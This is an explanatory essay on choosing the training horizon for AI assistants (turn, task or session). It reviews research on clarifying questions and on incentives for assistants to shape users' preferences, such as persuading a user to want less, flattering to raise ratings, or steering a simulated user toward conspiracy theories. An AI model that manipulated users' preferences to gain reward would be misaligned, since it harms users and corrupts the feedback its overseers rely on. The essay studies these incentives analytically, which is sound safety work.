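# Where to End the Training Horizon of AI Assistants: at the Task, at the Session or Later

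## What does it mean to end an assistant's training horizon at a task or a session?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring the results of its actions and making high-scoring actions more likely. Developers use it to turn language models, which predict text, into AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often with scores that reflect what people approve of. One reply can affect many later ones, so the developer has to decide how far ahead a reply's consequences count. This distance is called the training horizon. A short horizon can leave an assistant poor at planning and asking questions, while a long one can reward it for changing what its users want. One proposal is to end the horizon when a task or conversation ends.

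Suppose that Maya, who works for a town council, uses an assistant to write a report on flood defences. They settle the outline on Monday, draft the chapters on Wednesday and revise them on Friday. Each of these conversations is a session. A turn is one message from Maya and the assistant's reply, and each session has four turns, which makes twelve in all. A task is a piece of work that Maya wants done. The report is one task, and it takes up every turn except turn 4, when she asks for help with an unrelated email, which is a separate task. A task can therefore be longer than a session, like the report, or shorter, like the email.

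An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up reward before starting again from zero. Maya has tasks and sessions whether or not anyone trains an assistant, but episodes exist only in training, and the developer decides where they begin and end. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) makes this point about reinforcement learning in general and illustrates it with a self-driving car. If the designer sets the horizon too short, the car may learn to brake hard just before each stop sign. If the horizon is too long, the car may learn to drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for busy junctions miles ahead.

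### The return and four places to cut it off

Training maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over the horizon. If r(t) is the reward at turn t, the return for the reply at that turn is

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r(T)

Here T is the last turn whose reward counts. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that gives rewards less weight the further off they are. With γ = 1, every reward up to T counts in full. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this form in its theory of how an AI system should treat people whose preferences change. With γ = 0, only the present reward counts, whatever T is. Nobody knows in advance how a conversation will go, so training maximises the expected return, an average over the ways it might go.

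When the assistant replies at turn 2, early on Monday, Maya has asked for an outline but hasn't said who will read the report. The assistant could write the outline at once, ask her who the readers are, or persuade her to want a short bulleted report, which is easier to write to her satisfaction. The third option is an example of preference shaping, which means changing what a user wants or approves of, whether or not anyone intended it.

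Some invented figures show why the cut-off matters. Compared with an immediate outline, the question lowers reward by 0.4 at turn 2, then raises it by 0.5 at turn 3 and by 0.1 at each of Wednesday's four turns. The persuasion lowers reward by 0.3 at turn 2 and raises it by 0.02 at every later turn, on any task, because Maya has become slightly easier to please. With γ = 1, the net gain or loss is as follows.

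| Cut-off | Rewards that count for the reply at turn 2 | Asking who the readers are | Persuading Maya to want less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | Turn 2 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| Session | Turns 2 to 4 | +0.10 | −0.26 |
| Task | Turns 2, 3 and 5 to 12 | +0.50 | −0.12 |
| None | Turn 2 and every later turn, on any task | +0.50 | +1.70 after 100 later turns |

If the horizon ends at the turn, the question counts as a loss. This is myopic training, in which each action earns reward only for its immediate result. Carroll and colleagues classify standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as myopic. In RLHF, developers fit a model to people's judgements of replies and then train the assistant to score well on it. If a whole reply counts as one action, this training usually maximises the score of the next reply, regardless of the rest of the conversation.

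With a cut-off at the session or the task, only asking yields a net gain. With no cut-off, both asking and persuading do, and persuading yields more. The figures were chosen to favour the middle two rows, and they do so only narrowly. Sixteen later turns are enough for persuasion to make up its initial loss, so if the report took twenty turns, persuasion would yield a net gain within the task as well.

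Discounting limits the horizon gradually by giving later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten turns away counts for about a third of its full value. The gains from persuasion, summed over an endless future, then come to 0.02 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.18. This is less than the 0.3 that persuasion gives up, so asking the question still earns more reward. At γ = 0.99, the same gains come to 1.98, so persuasion earns more. In *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues (2021) treat a lower discount factor and a smaller number of steps as two ways to shorten the same problem. They study recommender systems, the software that picks which products or videos to show. However, a discount reduces reward by the same factor each turn, regardless of where Maya's sessions and tasks end.

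Training that treats each session as an episode also assumes that one session doesn't affect the next. Mazoure and colleagues point out that it draws the opening situation of every session from one fixed distribution, although in reality how one session ends affects how the next begins, or whether it happens at all. They consider this a defect because a shop wants its recommendations to bring customers back, and they correct it by adding a bonus at the end of each session equal to the estimated reward from all later ones. But someone who wants the horizon to end at the session wants training to ignore how a session affects later ones.

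Their bonus also shows that episode length alone does not determine the horizon. An episode can end on Monday with a reward that includes a forecast of Friday's reward. The choice of measure can also extend the horizon beyond the episode. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on watch time over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues prove that, even though each video is chosen separately, repeated retraining on such a measure converges on the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find, if the predictions are accurate enough. They suggest treating the longest horizon in the measure as the system's real one. By that standard, an assistant would have a one-month horizon if each reply were scored on whether the user renewed a subscription the next month, however short its episodes were.

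### What the assistant reads and what training rewards

The cut-off determines which later rewards count towards a reply, such as whether Friday's rewards count towards Wednesday's replies. It does not limit what the assistant can read. A language model produces each reply from its context, which is the conversation so far and anything else the developer's software adds. The context may include persistent memory, meaning notes about a user that the assistant writes in one session and reads in later ones. On Wednesday, it might include a note from Monday that the readers are councillors with no training in engineering. Under any of the four cut-offs, the assistant can use that note, and training can reward it for doing so.

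Mazoure and colleagues use notation that separates a system's memory from its training horizon. They describe a user's situation by the state of the current session, the recommendations currently available, and a profile that carries over between sessions. A system can take the profile as input even if training adds up reward only within one session. An assistant with no memory can also have a long horizon, if training credits Monday's replies for Maya's return on Friday.

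A session cut-off awkwardly rewards the assistant for using a note in its memory but not for writing one. If a note written in Monday's session first helps on Wednesday, that benefit doesn't count toward Monday's reward.

### Episode length and planning depth

In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues distinguish two meanings of a horizon of H steps. H can be the length of an episode, which ends at a fixed point, so the number of remaining steps falls by one with each action. H can also be a planning depth. In that case, the system takes the action that would be best if H steps remained, then plans again with H steps still ahead.

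Their example offers two actions, stay and go. Staying leads back to the same position and yields a long-run average reward of 1 per step. Going brings an immediate reward g, which must be larger than 1 for the example to work, but the long-run average after it is 0. In an episode of H steps, the best course is to stay until the last step and then go, for a total of (H − 1) + g. With a planning depth of 2 or more, every plan also ends with going, but the system carries out only the first step of each plan, which is to stay, so it never goes. It goes only at a depth of 1, because it then ignores rewards beyond the present step.

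The same pattern appears in their model of clickbait, content that gets a click now but reduces trust later. In a two-step episode, the best policy serves ordinary news first and clickbait at the end. With a planning depth of two, the policy never serves clickbait.

Suppose that turn 8 is Maya's last on Wednesday, and that a reply glossing over a gap in her draft would please her then but annoy her on Friday. If each session is an episode, Friday's annoyance does not count, and training favours glossing over the gap. A planning depth of four turns would count Friday's losses, but it would also count Friday's gains, including any from persuasion, so it would not keep the sessions separate. The proposal to stop at a task or session therefore has to mean ending the episode there, which leaves the incentive to gloss over problems on the last turn. How much this affects the assistant's replies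 probably depends on whether it can tell that a turn is the last, and users seldom announce it.

### The argument for a cut-off at the task or session

The case for the proposal has three premises.

1. The benefits of collaboration, such as clarifying and planning, arrive within the task.
2. The returns from preference shaping arrive mostly in later sessions.
3. A cut-off in training really removes the incentive to seek those later returns.

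If all three premises are true, a developer can keep the rewards that make an assistant a good collaborator and drop most of the reward for changing its user. The premises come from several lines of work, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

By the end of a task, collaboration has made up for the reward it loses at first, which supports a task cut-off more than a session cut-off. In the example, Maya's answer about her readers added 0.9 to later reward, but 0.4 of that came on Wednesday, after a session cut-off on Monday evening. A task cut-off would count that 0.4. However, someone has to mark where the task ends, and if a report takes three sessions, a task cut-off also counts the reward from persuasion in two more sessions.

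Returns from preference shaping can be expected to come late because people change slowly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) observes that a recommender system cannot make a user addicted in a single step, but a capable system that optimises over many steps could do so gradually. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues adds that steps spent on influence could have earned reward in other ways, so influence raises total reward only if the horizon is long enough to make up the loss. Using a formal model of changing preferences, the paper also gives a strict test, under which an influence incentive exists when every reward-maximising policy changes the user's preferences from the course they would have taken without the system. The premise needs the word "mostly" because some influence earns reward at once, as when flattery raises the rating of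 the reply that contains it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) is the main source for the claim that a cut-off removes the incentive. They argue that a change in a system's users can improve its performance only in the future, so a learner that maximises present reward has nothing to gain from one. In their terms, an incentive is present if the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

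In these terms, a session cut-off should hide the incentive to shape Maya's preferences but not remove it. If Maya becomes easier to please, she still gives higher ratings on Friday, and a change in the training procedure could reveal that incentive. Krueger and colleagues ran experiments in which learners that should have been myopic were not, and they call myopia "non-trivial to implement".

Hiding an incentive to change something also protects that thing less than guarding it directly. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) removed simulated recommender systems' incentive to alter users' tastes. The tastes drifted more slowly but still drifted, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

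Researchers had already disagreed about whether short horizons are safer. The 2024 paper cites Krueger and colleagues and the 2023 paper on manipulation in support of keeping systems myopic. The 2023 paper warns that platforms that adopt long-term measures to reduce clickbait make long-horizon manipulation possible, and that it will probably be harder to detect. Farquhar and colleagues, however, restate a 2021 result by Tom Everitt and others that a system that makes a single decision can have an incentive to control something, such as a person's opinion, exactly when a causal path runs from the decision through that thing to the reward. A chat reply fits this description because Maya reads it and may change her mind before she rates it. In a 2019 talk on YouTube's recommender system, cited by Carroll and colleagues, Minmin Chen suggested that a longer horizon can even remove some incentives,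 because the total reward then includes the later losses caused by clickbait.

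## How much do clarifying and planning gain from rewards beyond the next turn?

A reward that covers only the current reply includes the drawbacks of asking Maya about her readers but not the later benefits. Planning has the same problem, because an outline that makes later chapters easier to write may look no better than any other outline when the assistant produces it.

The usual way of collecting human judgements makes this worse. Annotators read a conversation and rank several candidates for the next reply, so they compare a clarifying question with a finished answer without seeing what the question would have led to. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) uses double-turn preferences, which extend the comparison by just one exchange. Annotators answer the clarifying question themselves and see the model's reply before they choose. Models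 trained on these judgements answered factual questions better than models trained on single-turn judgements, and they could also learn when not to ask.

Most assistants seldom ask clarifying questions. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. They then built a test, VagueBench, by removing parts of complete requests. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points on its economic implications becomes "Help me work on this article". On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%. Two human annotators, who could also see the complete requests, reviewed 50 of these versions and judged that all of them called for a question.

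These rates may have a cause other than a short horizon. A single instruction encouraging questions raised the rate of another model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 2.0% to 47.2%, so that model could already ask. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it had been trained to answer directly. An experiment can isolate the effect of a longer horizon only if it changes the horizon and keeps the rest of the reward the same.

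### How CollabLLM scores a reply by what follows it

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by simulating the conversation that comes after it. A user simulator, which is a language model playing the user, talks with the assistant for up to w more turns. The multi-turn reward for the reply m is the expected score of the whole conversation, including the simulated part:

MR(m) = E[ R(h + m + f | g) ]

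Here h is the conversation before the reply, f is the simulated continuation, and g is the user's goal, which is given to the simulator but not to the assistant. E is the average over possible continuations, of which Wu and colleagues sample three for each reply. The look-ahead window is w. When w = 0 there is no continuation, so the score covers only the conversation up to and including the reply.

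The score R has a part for the task and a part for the user's experience:

R = S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J

S measures how well the latest solution in the conversation meets the goal, for example whether a program passes its tests. The middle term is a penalty for length, based on the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and capped at 1. J is another language model's rating, between 0 and 1, of qualities such as how engaging and interactive the assistant was.

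Training then makes replies with a high multi-turn reward more likely. In online DPO (direct preference optimisation), the model learns from pairs of replies to the same message, one with a higher multi-turn reward than the other. The window moves forward with the conversation, so w is a planning depth, not an episode length. For example, the window for a reply at turn 4 extends to turn 6.

One of the paper's examples shows the effect of the window. A user asks for a function that tokenizes a text file (splits it into words) with the Python library NLTK, but doesn't say which tokenizer to use or whether to clean up the text first. In reply A, the assistant writes the function immediately and adds steps the user didn't request, converting the text to lower case and removing punctuation and common words such as "the". In reply B, the assistant asks which tokenizer to use, how to handle errors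 and whether the user has installed NLTK.

Wu and colleagues scored both replies under several rewards. A language model that rated only the helpfulness of the reply rated A higher, which looks more complete. The task score alone was zero for both, because A's program is wrong and B contains no program. Adding the user-experience terms put B slightly ahead. The multi-turn reward was much higher for B, especially at w = 2 and w = 3, because the simulated user could answer and the assistant could then write a program from the answer. The conversation that began with questions ended with a program that passed all its tests. In the other, the simulated user corrected some of the unrequested steps, but the final program was still wrong.

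A clarifying question can earn credit for the task only if the window includes both the user's answer and the program. At w = 0, the question can earn credit for being engaging and brief, but not for improving the program.

### What the look-ahead gained

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, to help a simulated user write an article, write a program or solve a hard maths problem. The table compares the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, and the version trained by online DPO.

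| Task | Measure | Original | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | Similarity to a reference article (BLEU score) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Program | Pass rate on tests (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Maths | Correct answers (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

Compared with the instructed model, task performance rose by an average of 18.5% (5% for articles, 18% for programs and 32% for maths). These are relative gains, and the absolute gains are only two to four points. Interactivity rose by 46.3%, but that figure needs more caution because a language model rated it on a scale on which an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" gets top marks, and the training reward already included a rating of the same quality.

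These comparisons also mix two changes, since CollabLLM had extra training as well as a longer horizon. To separate them, Wu and colleagues trained models on article writing with the full reward at w = 0, 1, 2 and 3. All four rewards covered interactivity and brevity, but only the last three counted later turns. The models trained with those three did better on similarity to the reference, length and interactivity, and longer windows generally did better. They chose w = 2 as a compromise between these gains and the computation needed to simulate more conversation. This is the best evidence in the paper that the horizon itself matters, but it comes from one task and one small model.

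They also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least eight exchanges with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. People spent 10.4% less time with it than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the instructed model, which often asked needless questions.

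Ratings of the original model fell between turns 6 and 9, while CollabLLM's ratings rose as the conversation went on. The conversations Wu and colleagues generated for training averaged about five turns, and the reward extended only two turns ahead. This short look-ahead was evidently enough to produce an assistant that people still liked in a longer conversation.

### The cost of asking too often

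CollabLLM also learned to ask clarifying questions when it didn't need to. Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on programming with Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories. Some of the questions are ambiguous. For example, after a story about a trip to the zoo with grandparents, "Where did they go when they left?" might refer to leaving the zoo or to the grandparents leaving the child. The model should ask for clarification only if the question is ambiguous, and otherwise answer it.

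On ambiguous questions, the share of right responses rose from 16.3% to 52.8%. On clear questions it fell from 90.4% to 72.3%, so the model asked for clarification on more than a quarter of the questions that didn't need it. If both mistakes are equally bad, the training helps overall only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous. Real requests may well exceed that share, going by Zhang and colleagues' count, although a request that lacks information is not quite the same as an ambiguous question. The right balance also depends on the work, since a needless question about an email wastes a few seconds, while a wrong guess about who will read a flood report could waste a day.

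Over-asking seems avoidable even when a model is trained to look ahead. After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B with a method called DialogGRPO, it asked questions on 91.2% of the vaguest requests but on only 5.2% of complete ones. The original model asked on 1.6% of complete requests, and on 42.8% when an instruction encouraged questions.

When Zhang and colleagues ran the published CollabLLM model on VagueBench, it asked for clarification on only 4.4% of the vaguest requests, compared with 1.2% for the original Llama model. On Abg-CoQA, it had asked for clarification on about half of the ambiguous questions, so what it learned from programs carried over to Abg-CoQA but hardly at all to VagueBench. Training the same Llama model with DialogGRPO raised the rate on VagueBench's vaguest requests to 82.0%, but the training requests were of the same type as those in the test.

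### Why a long horizon is not enough

A reward for the whole conversation credits useful questions, but it does not show which ones were useful. It also cannot reinforce a question the assistant never asks.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, compared several ways of sharing out reward over conversations of up to 16 turns. They built eight environments, each with a simulated user. In one, the assistant must guess what the user is thinking of, and in another it must find out what the user wants from a trip. They trained the assistant with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several conversations from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

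When each turn received only its own reward, most turns received none and training collapsed. Qian and colleagues explain this with the guessing game, where a question brings no reward but narrows down the possible answers. Training worked best when every turn in a conversation got equal credit for one overall score, which discounted later rewards. The larger of their two models, with eight billion parameters, then averaged 0.565, compared with 0.508 when the overall score was an undiscounted sum. The smaller model, with four billion parameters, averaged 0.527 and 0.466 respectively, up from 0.293 before any training.

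The comparison favours a reward that covers the whole conversation but gives less weight to later turns. Giving all turns equal credit is crude, though. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) objects that this kind of training treats clarification as an opaque part of the conversation, because the final score does not show how much each question helped. Qian and colleagues concede that their more detailed credit schemes also could not tell an insightful question from an irrelevant one.

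Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, offer a clearer case of a long horizon failing. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths, programming and writing with a reward for the whole conversation, of up to four rounds in maths and six in the other tasks. The reward was the task score minus a small penalty for the user's time and reading. In the simplest version, which used only GRPO, the instructions for programming and writing required the model to ask clarifying questions. But in writing it handed in its first draft immediately in every conversation, and in programming it stopped at its first program and never corrected a failing one.

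The likely reason is that GRPO can reinforce only behavior that appears in the sampled conversations. The model had finished every writing conversation in one turn before training too, so there were no questions to reward. Similarly, Qian and colleagues found that their models improved much more when they first learned from examples of good conversations, and that models that began reinforcement learning without them soon stopped improving.

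Zeng and colleagues got better results by changing what the assistant does before it replies. In each round, the assistant can ask a question, write a draft or submit its last draft. When it writes a draft, it also predicts the user's reply. If the predicted reply sounds dissatisfied, the assistant revises the draft, up to three times, before showing it. During training, the simulated user responds to the hidden drafts too, and the assistant learns to predict those responses.

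With the same reward as the simplest version, the full method raised the score from 74.1 to 79.6 in maths, from 48.9 to 51.1 in programming and from 17.9 to 19.1 in writing. Learning to predict replies accounted for much of this. Without it, the new procedure scored 77.8 in maths, 18.0 in writing and 47.0 in programming, which was lower than the simplest version's score. The assistant that learned to predict also needed 8% fewer replies from the user in programming and 17% fewer in writing. All these versions had the same horizon, so the extra gain came from learning to anticipate one reply.

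With the full method, the model ended up almost never asking questions in maths, where the problem is complete from the start, but questions made up about a third of its actions in writing. When Zeng and colleagues added a bonus for varying its choice of action, the model asked more often and scored lower on all three tasks, dropping from 79.6 to 72.6 in maths. The bonus also makes the timing of each action more random, so some of the loss may come from badly timed questions rather than from asking more of them.

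A developer could instead reward the question itself. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) doubted that rewards for outcomes alone would reliably teach clarification, so they designed rewards for when and what to ask. They report a success rate 80% higher than the original model's. The developer then has to define a good question in advance, which is easier in a narrow task than in open conversation. A good question also doesn't guarantee a good result. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that in multi-turn question answering, models' main weakness is how they use the clarification they receive.

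### How many turns ahead the reward has to look

Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring the value of look-ahead separately. Before training, a stronger model proposes several questions for each point in a conversation, and a simulated user answers them. This produces a map of possible conversations. Each question on the map gets a score:

score = immediate gain + look-ahead value

The immediate gain depends on how many missing pieces of information the user's answer supplies, up to a cap. The look-ahead value is an average over several routes on the map from that answer to the end of the conversation. It measures how well the information gathered by the end covers the user's request, minus a penalty for each turn. Training favours questions that score higher than the alternatives at the same point.

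They then removed each part of the score in turn. The table shows how well the final answers covered the original requests, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises omissions and unsupported assumptions.

| Reward used in training | Only the aim is vague | Aim and details are vague |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Immediate gain only | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Look-ahead value only | 0.60 | 0.66 |
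| Both | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The immediate gain alone produced 60% of the full improvement when only the aim was vague and about 75% when the details were vague too. So an assistant can learn to ask clarifying questions with a very short horizon if the reward measures the right thing. This reward differs slightly from the next-turn reward of ordinary RLHF because it depends on the user's answer in the following turn. It also requires a list of what the user left out. Zhang and colleagues had one because they removed the information themselves, but no such list exists for real users.

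Without the look-ahead value, the assistant still gathered almost as much information per question, but the coverage of its final answers fell by 0.06 to 0.07. This suggests that it chose questions that were productive at the time but led to a worse end result. Of all the comparisons in these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring planning separately from clarifying, and the effect is modest.

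The other studies with gains looked ahead by different amounts. CollabLLM improved with one to three turns of look-ahead and used two. Zeng and colleagues rewarded whole conversations of at most four or six rounds, but much of their improvement came from predicting a single reply. Qian and colleagues allowed 16 turns, but their most persistent model earned its last reward after 6.6 turns on average. Neither study tried shorter limits, so their results do not show that the gains needed the full length.

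Most of the benefit of clarifying seems to arrive within one to three turns, well within a session. This supports the first premise and suggests that a training horizon extending to the end of the session is usually longer than necessary for clarifying.

The evidence on planning is thinner because the tasks are small. The people in the CollabLLM study wrote documents of 200 to 500 words, and the programming tasks ask for a single function. None of the tasks resembles Maya's report, where a poor outline on Monday might cause trouble only on Friday. Every experiment also stops at the end of a conversation, so none covers questions that prove worth the user's time only in later sessions, or the repeated work with one user that the MultiSessionCollab benchmark tests.

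### Goals that the assistant cannot change

In almost all of these experiments, the user's goal is fixed before the conversation starts. Wu and colleagues give the simulated user a finished document that represents what would satisfy the user, and instruct it to steer the conversation back whenever it strays. The task score measures how closely the final text resembles that document. In the programming task of Zeng and colleagues, the simulated user has a private specification and may not invent new requirements. Zhang and colleagues fix the hidden information in each request, but acknowledge that real preferences "may emerge or change during the interaction".

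The fixed goal makes the experiments repeatable, but it also rules out preference shaping. An assistant might persuade a simulated user to want a short bulleted report, but the score would still compare the result with the original document, so the persuasion would not improve the task score. At most, it might end the conversation early and reduce the length penalty. Because no policy can change the goal used for scoring, there is no influence incentive under the strict test of Carroll and colleagues. The experiments therefore cannot show whether training that rewards clarification would also produce preference shaping in people, whose goals do change.

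In one of Qian and colleagues' environments, unlike the others, the task is to change the user's mind. The simulated user begins by strongly agreeing with a controversial claim, and the assistant's reward depends on how many of six steps it moves the user towards strong disagreement. The four-billion-parameter model scored 0.40 before training and between 0.45 and 0.58 afterwards, depending on how training divided the reward. Reinforcement learning can evidently make an assistant better at changing a simulated user's opinion within one conversation. But the training rewarded persuasion directly, so the result does not show whether persuasion would be a by-product of rewarding good work or satisfied users.

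Participants in the CollabLLM study of 201 people, by contrast, were free to change their minds. They began with a rough idea, and one of them praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of". The assistant may have helped this person discover what they already wanted, or it may have given them a new preference. Either could raise satisfaction. Each participant wrote notes about the piece before the conversation, but the study reports only ratings and time spent, not how far the finished text moved from those notes. Even that comparison would need a control group, because people also change their plans when they write alone.

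## When does changing a user's preferences become worthwhile as the horizon grows?

Most of those experiments kept the user's goal fixed. To show when persuasion would raise the return, a model must let the user change and let the user's scores change as a result. Carroll and colleagues built such a model for their 2024 paper on changing preferences. They tested it on small invented examples, not on real users, but it can be used to calculate the horizon at which influence begins to raise the return. The second premise holds only if that horizon falls after the cut-off.

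### A model of a user who can change

Theorists usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and one reward function that scores every step. A Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), written M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, also includes the person whose judgement sets the scores, and this person can change.

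| Symbol | Meaning | In Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states of the world outside the person's mind | The draft report and the conversation so far |
| Θ | Possible cognitive states of the person | Wanting a full report, or wanting a short bulleted one |
| A | Actions open to the system | The replies it could give |
| T | The probability of each next state and next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action | How likely a reply is to improve the draft or change what Maya wants |
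| R_θ | A separate reward function for each cognitive state θ (theta) | The score Maya would give a reply in that state of mind |

A cognitive state is everything about a person that affects the scores they give, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues use this broad term because current methods of learning from clicks or ratings cannot reliably tell a settled preference from a passing mood.

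Since the same reply can earn different scores from the same person at different times, there may be no single best policy until someone decides whose scores count. The paper compares eight ways to decide. The one closest to ordinary reinforcement learning is the real-time reward objective, in which the person scores each step as they are at that step:

U_RT = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … , for H steps in all

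Here s is the state, a is the action and H is the horizon. This is the return with γ = 1, except that the scorer may change along the way. A recommender system that learns from clicks has roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

Influence needs something to compare it with, since people also change without any help from a machine. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy π with an inaction policy, π_noop, which does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states they pass through:

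P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

Under the strict test, an objective creates an influence incentive only if every policy that maximises it changes the natural course of the person's preferences.

In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues used a looser definition, under which an incentive exists for any behaviour that increases the reward a system receives in training. The newer test excludes behaviour that raises reward but isn't part of an optimal policy, though it includes side effects. Suppose a system earns reward only for acting at random, and its random actions happen to change the user. The change doesn't increase the reward, but every optimal policy produces it, so the test counts it as incentivised. Carroll and colleagues defend this breadth by citing the simulated recommender systems of Farquhar and colleagues, where users' tastes drifted even after the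 direct incentive to change them was gone.

The definition also covers both welcome and unwelcome changes. If the assistant teaches Maya how engineers estimate flood risk, and she then wants a different report, it has influenced her. A clarifying question can also influence her. The second premise is therefore only about influence that raises later scores without serving the user.

Inaction is hard to define for an assistant as well. It could mean silence, a refusal or a plain answer with no advice, and each would give a different baseline. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive choice in their clickbait example and admit that this is "somewhat arbitrary".

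### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the paper's main example, a system has one user, Bob. At each step, it either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing him conspiracy theories puts him in an influenced state for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He gives these scores:

| Bob's current state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
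|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts in his natural state, so he scores the first conspiracy theory at −100. If the system keeps showing them, he scores every later one at 100.

| Horizon | Do nothing throughout | Show conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

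Switching between the two actions never beats the better of these courses. At horizon 3, for instance, one step of inaction followed by two of conspiracy theories earns 10 − 100 + 100 = 10. The best policy therefore leaves Bob alone at horizons 1 and 2 and influences him from horizon 3 onwards. (A summary table in the paper lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, which contradicts both these scores and the main text.)

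The same calculation works for any influence that has a single initial cost C and then gains g at every later step, both measured against the best course without influence. It pays when g × (H − 1) is greater than C, or

H > 1 + C/g

By influencing Bob, the system loses 110 at the first step (10 minus −100) and gains 90 at each later one (100 minus 10). Influence is therefore worthwhile when the horizon H exceeds 2.2, so the shortest such horizon is three steps. By persuading Maya, the system loses 0.3 at first and gains 0.02 at each later turn, so persuasion is worthwhile when H exceeds 16, which means a horizon of at least 17 turns.

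Even if −100 understates how much Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist, a score of −1,000 would only delay the result to horizon 13. Carroll and colleagues consider a stronger objection, in which natural Bob's aversion grows with the horizon so that it always outweighs the later gains. They reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two would keep adjusting their scores to outweigh each other's forever.

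They also question whether it makes sense to add up scores from two versions of a person who disagree this deeply. That is a good reason to doubt that a total of 100 means Bob is better off, but it does not weaken the prediction about training, because training adds up the scores whether or not the sum means anything.

The numbers also don't show whether the influence is bad. In another of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudges at first, but wants to keep getting them once she has more energy. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so the optimal policy is also the same, and a horizon that prevents the influence on Bob also prevents it on Diana. Yet many people would welcome the result for Diana and object to it for Bob.

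### Users who become easier to please

Influenced Bob likes being shown conspiracy theories, but influencing a user can be worthwhile even if the user does not enjoy it. In an appendix, the paper describes a user who prefers inaction in both cognitive states. The user scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in the original state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in the influenced state.

With a horizon of 1, doing nothing is better because it earns 5, while influencing the user earns 0. With a horizon of 2, the best course is to influence the user and then do nothing, which earns 0 + 25 = 25, compared with 10 for doing nothing twice. The second step earns more because the influenced user gives higher scores to everything, including inaction. The persuasion in Maya's case also makes her easier to please on every task, but here the gain is so large compared with the initial loss that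 one extra step is enough to make influence worthwhile.

The timing of the score also matters. Under what Carroll and colleagues call the final reward objective, the person scores every step at the end, with whatever preferences the system has left them. Showing Bob a conspiracy theory then earns 100 even with a horizon of one step, because influenced Bob gives the score, while inaction earns 10. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to this objective, since people judge a reply after reading it, and the reply may already have flattered them or hidden information from them. If influence acts before the score, the system has no early loss of reward to make up, so even the shortest horizon leaves the incentive to influence the person in place.

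If every step is scored by the preferences Bob has in his initial state, by contrast, inaction scores 10 per step and conspiracy theories score −100, so influencing him never becomes worthwhile. This protects Bob only because he starts with views he would want to keep. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the same objective would reward the system for keeping him one, even if he happened to change his mind.

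### Influence that needs several steps

Carroll and colleagues trace the disagreement over whether short horizons are safer to three effects of the horizon, which can pull in different directions.

Changing a user's preferences can become worthwhile as the horizon grows partly because a longer episode makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes five turns to teach a user a difficult idea or wear down an objection, an assistant cannot finish in a three-turn episode. It never receives the reward that would follow, so training cannot reinforce the behavior. Any influence that fits into a short episode also fits into a longer one, so lengthening the episode can only add possibilities.

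This argument assumes that each episode starts with a user unaffected by earlier episodes. That can be true of simulated users but not of Maya, because a change that begins on Monday may still be under way on Wednesday.

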